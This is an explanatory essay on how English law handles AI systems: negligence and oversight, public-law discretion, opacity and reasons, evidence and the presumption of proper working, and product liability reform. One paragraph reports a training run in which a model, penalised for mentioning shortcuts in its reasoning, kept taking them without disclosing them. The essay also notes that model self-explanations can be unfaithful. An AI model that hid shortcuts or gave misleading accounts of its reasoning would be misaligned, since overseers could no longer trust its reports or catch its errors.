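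A large Swedish trial of breast screening, MASAI, had a better result. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 on more than 100,000 women in the trial. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram, but the trial used AI to assign two to the highest-risk scans and one to most of the others. The AI also marked suspicious areas for them. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI.

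These studies tested different tasks and systems, so they don't contradict each other. But they make it hard to defend a general rule that a human must review every output. AI systems have also improved. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes studies in which newer models did better than physicians at diagnosis, choosing tests and recommending treatment. A hospital that requires a human to review each output should be able to show that its reviewers catch more errors than they introduce.

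### Why human review fails

The Law Commission describes two ways in which people come to trust automated systems too much. One is automation complacency, which means monitoring a system less closely because it usually works. For example, if a radiologist reviews 50 AI reports a day and one in 1,000 contains a serious error, the radiologist will see such an error only about once a month, and their attention could easily slip in between.

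Automation bias affects people who are paying attention but trust the system so much that they neglect other information, such as symptoms that do not fit the diagnosis. Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, found that the radiologists they studied trusted the AI too little, so telling reviewers to be more sceptical could make matters worse. It might help to have radiologists record their own opinion before they see the system's. Hospitals could also insert cases with known errors to test whether reviewers are still checking, much as airports add fake images of weapons to baggage scans.

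Reviewers also need to know what sort of error to expect. For example, a hospital may not know that a developer trained an AI system mostly on adults, or that the system performs poorly on images from older scanners. The Law Commission suggests that the developer or distributor may have, or ought to have, a duty to tell users about such limits.

The UKJT partly recognises this duty. According to Mandagere, it thinks that the developer of a scan-reading application may owe a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that harmful errors were likely and that radiologists would find them difficult to detect. The taskforce cites *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), a Canadian case in which a breast implant ruptured and the manufacturer had not adequately warned the surgeon of the risk. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer can rely on a doctor to pass on a warning only if the doctor knows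 about as much as the manufacturer does. By the same reasoning, a notice that "a clinician must check all results" should not free a developer from liability for errors that no clinician could see.

This doesn't help when the developer doesn't know about the problem either, which might happen if careful testing did not reveal a bias in the AI's training data. Everyone could then have acted reasonably, and the patient might have no one to hold liable.

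### How much oversight a use of AI needs

The Law Commission describes a range of human checking. At one end, a specialist reviews every AI diagnosis and treatment plan before a patient sees it. At the other, a customer service chatbot answers people directly, and a human gets involved only when a query or complaint is escalated. The Commission does not say where other uses fall in this range, but its examples suggest that it matters how serious a mistake would be and how much productivity a business or public body would lose by checking.

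How much people check an AI's output should also depend on who is likely to notice a mistake and whether anyone can put it right. If a shop's chatbot gives the wrong delivery date, the customer finds out when the parcel doesn't arrive. A patient whom a system wrongly clears of cancer may not find out for a year. A single chatbot could also need more oversight for some questions than for others. An airline might safely let its chatbot give out baggage allowances but have staff confirm its answers about refunds, since customers may spend hundreds of pounds relying on them.

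A bank might also oversee an AI system by checking a random sample of its outputs, monitoring complaints and stopping the system if errors rise, rather than by reading every output. Legal Futures quotes the UKJT's view that a professional who "fails to exercise oversight" of a system's outputs is likely to be negligent, but this doesn't settle whether sampling is enough. Under the reasonable professional test, sampling could be enough for sorting documents in a lawsuit but far too little for diagnosing tumours.

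### Public bodies and discretion

Officials in public authorities must also actually exercise any discretion that Parliament gives them. A court can quash a decision if the official fettered that discretion by applying a policy so rigidly that individual circumstances could make no difference.

Authorities may still have policies. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1971), the government refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, so it received no grant for them. The House of Lords upheld the refusal because officials had been willing to listen to the company's reasons for an exception.

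The Law Commission worries that officials will follow AI recommendations so habitually that they fetter their discretion without meaning to, and it admits that it is difficult to say when reliance goes that far. Officials who accept 98% of a system's recommendations might have stopped thinking, or the system might be right 98% of the time, so the rate of agreement doesn't settle the matter. A court would learn more from what happened when an applicant raised something the system had not considered, and from whether officials had the authority and time to disagree. For example, an official with 120 applications to decide in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each.

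The Law Commission cites Australia's Robodebt scheme as a warning about weak oversight of welfare systems. The scheme looked for overpaid benefits by spreading a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year and comparing the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits for the other half. Their average income was A$1,000 a fortnight, so they appeared to have hidden that amount each fortnight they were on benefits. The government then demanded repayment unless they could prove otherwise. The scheme was unlawful and caused serious harm, and a Royal Commission that investigated it made 57 recommendations.

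Robodebt shows how much harm an automated process can do when an agency stops checking individual cases and leaves the people affected to find the errors. The problem was not opacity, because the scheme relied on simple arithmetic rather than machine learning, and staff could have seen the flaw by working through a few files. It is also not a clear example of an agency fettering its discretion, because whether someone owes money is not a discretionary matter.

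### Who should set these duties

The Law Commission asks whether these duties should come from judges deciding cases, from guidance by regulators and industry bodies, or from a comprehensive AI statute. The UKJT's confidence in existing private law favours the first option. Case law can adjust to each profession and to better technology, but it develops only when someone sues, so the professional learns exactly what the duty required only after the harm has happened.

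Guidance can come earlier and be more specific. It also influences case law, because courts consider it when they decide what a reasonable professional would have done. But lawyers already had plenty of guidance about false citations before *Ayinde*, and the High Court concluded that "promulgating such guidance on its own is insufficient". According to Pratt's *Lawyers using AI*, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, has since consulted on the use of AI to prepare court documents. Rules of court would also bind people without lawyers, who account for most of Lee's entries.

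A statute could impose duties before anyone suffers harm, as the European Union's AI Act does by setting different requirements for different levels of risk. Detailed rules could become outdated, though. A law requiring a radiologist to read every scan might have seemed prudent in 2023 but could later stop hospitals from adopting a safer method. The case for legislation is stronger for welfare decisions and other public uses, where people may not know that an AI system was involved and often can't afford to go to court. Parliament could require public bodies to test such systems before use and to have staff check a sample of decisions, without specifying the technology.

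## How to explain and prove what an AI system did

Anyone who saw Robodebt's arithmetic could explain what was wrong with it. Opaque AI systems are harder to explain. A court can order a supplier to disclose a secret design, but that doesn't help if the model is too complicated for even its designers to understand.

### Secret systems

The Law Commission illustrates the problem of secrecy with the Wisconsin case *State v Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis admitted fleeing from the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge relied partly on a report from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely an offender is to reoffend. Loomis argued that he had a right to an individual sentence based on accurate information. He could not check the accuracy of the COMPAS assessment because its method was a trade secret.

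The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's challenge, partly because COMPAS had used public data and his own answers, and partly because the judge had not relied on the assessment alone. But Loomis could only check the information COMPAS used, not how it weighed that information. If one tool added 5 points for an arrest before the age of 18 and another added 25, an offender could confirm that the tool had his age right without knowing whether it gave that fact too much weight. If the company had published its formula, an expert could have worked out how much each answer contributed.

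Openness helped with another American algorithm, which picked out patients who might need extra care. It used past spending on a patient's health care to measure how ill they were. Black and white patients with the same past spending did not necessarily have the same needs, and the algorithm overlooked many very sick Black patients. Because the measure was known, people could find and correct the bias.

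### Systems that nobody fully understands

Meta lets anyone download some of its large language models. A lawyer with a copy has all the numbers that make up the model, but there may be billions, and no single one contains the reason for an answer. The Commission quotes the AI developer Anthropic's admission that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

The lawyer could ask the model for its reasons. The Commission warns that the model's answer may be unreliable, because it comes from the same statistical process as the original output and not from an understanding of the task. Researchers disagreed even in 2025 about how much models understand, but the warning applies either way, because a system could understand a task very well and still give an incomplete account of how it did it.

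*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that, during one training run, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly much less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A well-meaning public authority could cause a similar problem by training a system to give explanations that the authority's lawyers found acceptable. The system might stop mentioning applicants' postcodes but keep using them. We can't know from one training run how common this is, but the result is a good reason not to treat a model's explanation as proof.

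Some commentators object that this holds AI to a double standard. The Commission cites a 2019 article by John Zerilli and colleagues, who point out that human decisions are opaque too. Nobody can read an official's reasons from a brain scan, and officials may be mistaken about why they refused an application.

The usual reply is that courts can compare an official's explanation with notes and emails from the time, and that an official who lies to the court risks prosecution. A model's explanation has neither safeguard unless someone has kept good records. But investigators can give an AI system the same case again with one detail changed, which they can't do with a person.

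### Relevant and irrelevant factors

This kind of test would be useful in public law, where an authority must consider everything the law makes relevant to a decision and ignore everything irrelevant. In the Commission's example of a spousal visa application, the applicant's relationship with their partner is relevant, but the applicant's hair colour is not. If an AI system refuses the visa, it may be hard to show that the system considered the relationship, and harder still to show that it ignored hair colour.

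Investigators could give the system 10,000 old applications, change only the hair colour and see how many decisions change. If 300 change, but only 20 change when they rerun the applications unaltered, hair colour is almost certainly affecting the results. The investigators can reach that conclusion without understanding the model. But the authority must have kept the version of the system that made the decision, the supplier must allow the test, and the investigators must think of the right factor to change.

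The same difficulty arises when a human official makes the final decision after reading a system's risk score. If the score reflects an irrelevant factor, the official's decision may be unlawful even though the official never considered that factor.

An authority can't simply blame its supplier for this lack of knowledge. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force's use of automated facial recognition was unlawful, partly because the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software had a racial or gender bias. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, but the force had its own legal duty to consider equality. Authorities would therefore do well to negotiate access for testing before they buy a system.

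### Adequate reasons

English public authorities have no general duty to give reasons, but legislation or fairness often requires them to. The reasons must then let the person affected understand why the authority reached its decision, what it took into account and whether there are grounds for a challenge. "The system scored your application 31 out of 100" would not be enough. An official could add a fuller explanation, but if they had simply followed the score, that explanation would not be the real reason for the decision.

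In *R (Ames) v Lord Chancellor* (2018), the Legal Aid Agency, which pays lawyers to represent people who cannot afford them, used a calculator to decide what fee to offer barristers. It refused to show them the calculator. The High Court held that the offer was unlawful because the agency had breached its duty to be transparent and clear.

Disclosure was a good remedy in *Ames* because barristers can check a calculation. If the agency had used a large machine-learning model instead, they could have learned very little from a copy of it about whether the offer was right. Where the law requires reasons, an authority may need to choose a simpler system, even if a more complicated one is slightly more accurate.

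### Facts on which a power or duty depends

An authority's legal duty sometimes depends on a fact, such as a person's age. Under section 20 of the Children Act 1989, a council must provide accommodation for a child in need who requires it, so it has to know whether a young person without documents is under 18. The Law Commission says that courts give some deference to a human assessor's judgement, and asks how much they should give to an assessment by an opaque AI system.

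This question may be easier to answer for age assessments than the Commission suggests. In *R (A) v Croydon* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the court must decide for itself whether a person is a child if their age is disputed. An AI estimate would therefore be one piece of evidence among others, and the court could give it less weight if nobody could explain it.

The court would still need to know how often the system is wrong about people like the applicant. Suppose it estimates that someone is 19. If its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years, and applicants of nearby ages are equally common, there is about a 31% chance that the person is under 18. The court cannot work this out from the estimate alone, and the error rate may differ for ethnic groups on whom the developer did little testing.

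### What each side needs to obtain

The Law Commission expects that a victim bringing a private claim may have to prove why a system produced its output in order to show what caused the harm. If a diagnostic system missed a patient's cancer, the patient would want the original scan, the exact version of the model, its output, and a record of what the doctor saw and did. The developer's test results would help show whether the developer already knew about the problem.

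The patient would probably also need an expert to interpret this material. That could make a claim uneconomic, for example if the claim is worth £15,000 and the expert charges £40,000. Trade secrets are another obstacle, but not always a decisive one, because an English court can order disclosure of confidential documents and restrict who sees them, for example to the lawyers and experts in the case. The court can't obtain records that nobody kept, and it may be difficult to get documents from a foreign developer that isn't a party to the claim.

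Records matter even more when a system gives different answers to the same question. Suppose a health chatbot has a 1 in 200 chance of giving a particular piece of dangerous advice each time someone describes certain symptoms. An expert who repeats the question 100 times has about a 61% chance of never seeing that advice. Failing to reproduce it would therefore be weak evidence that the patient had invented it, whereas a saved copy of the conversation would show what the chatbot said.

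Good records can help defendants as well. A doctor accused of ignoring a warning may need the log to show that no warning appeared, and managers accused of recklessness may want to show what they had learned from testing.

### The presumption that computers work properly

When the Law Commission published its discussion paper, English criminal courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Until Parliament changed the law in 1999, prosecutors had to prove that a computer was working properly before they could use its output. The Commission had recommended dropping the requirement.

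The Post Office scandal showed how dangerous the presumption could be. After Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, showed money missing from local branches, courts convicted hundreds of the people who ran them. Horizon had faults that could create false shortfalls, but the defendants generally lacked the technical records to prove it. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice issued a call for evidence on whether to change the presumption.

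The presumption that a computer was working properly is even harder to apply to AI systems than to conventional software like Horizon. A calculator that gets a sum wrong is faulty, but a language model that invents a court case may be running as its developer expected, since such models sometimes produce false statements. So a court that presumes the system was working properly should not also presume that its output was true. The party relying on the output should have to show how accurate the system is at that particular task.

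### Evidence that people write with AI

AI can also affect evidence about matters that have nothing to do with AI. In *R v Gibson*, which the Court of Appeal decided in September 2026, Jerome Gibson had received 44 months in prison for offences including causing grievous bodily harm and threatening someone with a blade. The prosecution had given the sentencing judge a victim personal statement, which describes how a crime affected the victim.

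Dolan and Hill report in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (2026) that a police officer uploaded the victim's interview transcript to Microsoft Copilot and asked for the most impactful statement possible. The officer wanted it to meet the guideline's higher harm category and "make a judge or reader weep".

The sentencing judge relied on only two points, that Gibson had worn a balaclava and that the victim feared he meant to kill her. The victim had said both in her interview. The Court of Appeal was satisfied that the statement had not increased the sentence, so this ground of appeal failed. But the court called the officer's conduct "deplorable" and said that nobody should ever rely on such a statement in a criminal case. The officer is no longer on frontline duties and is under investigation.

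Police officers often write statements for witnesses. Dolan and Hill consider this proper if the contents are the witness's own evidence and the witness has read and adopted them. They think the court objected to the corruption of the evidence, not to AI itself. The case was unusually easy to prove because the court had the officer's instructions to Copilot and could compare the statement with the interview. Without these records, the court would have had little evidence beyond the statement's suspiciously dramatic style.

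In October 2026, the Civil Justice Council recommended requiring witnesses of fact to declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). Expert witnesses would have to make a similar declaration, with enough detail for the other side to test their evidence.

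Lawyers would not have to declare that AI helped with a written argument, as long as a named lawyer took responsibility for it. It makes sense to treat arguments differently from witness accounts, because a judge can assess an argument without knowing who drafted it, while a witness's account is valuable because it is what that person remembers.

The Council's remit is civil justice, so its proposals would not have applied to the statement in *Gibson*. A declaration also depends on the honesty of the person who signs it. Declarations may be more useful from experts, who have no obvious reason to hide that they used AI for a task such as analysing 50,000 log entries. The other side could then ask how the experts checked the analysis.

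### How product liability reform would ease proof

Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't always have to explain how the defect arose. APIL, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, gives the example of a fridge that catches fire and burns down a house. It doesn't matter whether the fault was in the fridge's AI system or in a capacitor.

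APIL worries that the manufacturer could show that the AI system was to blame, leaving the claimant to pursue the maker of an AI chip, probably abroad. This seems partly mistaken, because under the 1987 Act the maker of a finished product can be liable for a defect in one of its components. The worry is better founded if a later software update caused the fire, because the manufacturer has a defence if the product was not defective when supplied.

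A defect is harder to prove in a product that everyone expects to make occasional mistakes. A diagnostic system that misses one cancer in 50 might still be safer than any radiologist, so a single missed cancer does not prove it is defective. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University argues that the usual test suits products in a fixed condition but not AI products, which exhibit "behavior".

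On 8 October 2026, the Law Commission opened a consultation on reforming the Act. It provisionally proposes treating AI systems as products, adopting a clearer test of defect, and introducing a rebuttable presumption of defect in cases with exceptional evidential difficulties. Under that presumption, a court would treat the product as defective unless the defendant proved otherwise.

The presumption could decide a case like that of the domestic robot that injured an infant for reasons nobody could discover. The manufacturer would have to disprove a defect, so the lack of an explanation would count against it instead of possibly defeating the family's claim. The manufacturer could still point to its very large number of safe trials. The Commission would also keep the existing defences, updated for digital products, including one that protects a producer if scientific knowledge at the time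 could not have revealed the defect.

The presumption's usefulness would depend largely on what courts regard as "exceptional". Difficulties of proof that are unusual for a product such as a kettle may be normal for AI systems, so if judges compared each AI case only with other AI cases, the presumption would rarely help the people who most need it.

A claimant who benefits from the presumption might still have to prove causation. A patient, for example, would have to show that an earlier diagnosis would have led to a better outcome. Freshfields' *Changes on the horizon* notes that the European Union's revised directive includes presumptions to help consumers prove defect, causation or both. The Commission's list of key proposals includes no presumption of causation, but it does include a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases that are exceptionally hard to prove.

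Other proposals would make it easier to find someone to sue. Online marketplaces and the UK representatives of foreign producers could be liable, which would help when the developer is abroad. The Commission would also clarify who is liable after a substantial modification, and would allow claims for up to 25 years where harm is slow to appear. The Act covers injury and damage to property, and the proposals would add lost or corrupted data, so they would not help someone who wants to know why an authority refused a visa.

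### Parliament's criticism of existing remedies

The Joint Committee on Human Rights said in its September 2026 report that people often do not know AI has affected them. It had heard about systems that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause and profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected ethnic minorities. A worker who thinks a manager made the decision has no reason to ask for the system's records or hire an expert.

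The committee also thinks that technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to identify risks. They may also lack the evidence needed in a court case. For example, a claimant may sue a hospital when the developer holds the test results that both the claimant and the hospital need.

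The committee called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, the committee's 20 recommendations would impose duties of due diligence on both developers and the organisations that deploy their systems. A regulator with powers to inspect records and test systems could find faults that no individual could afford to investigate. Its findings would help claimants most if Parliament also let them use those findings in court.
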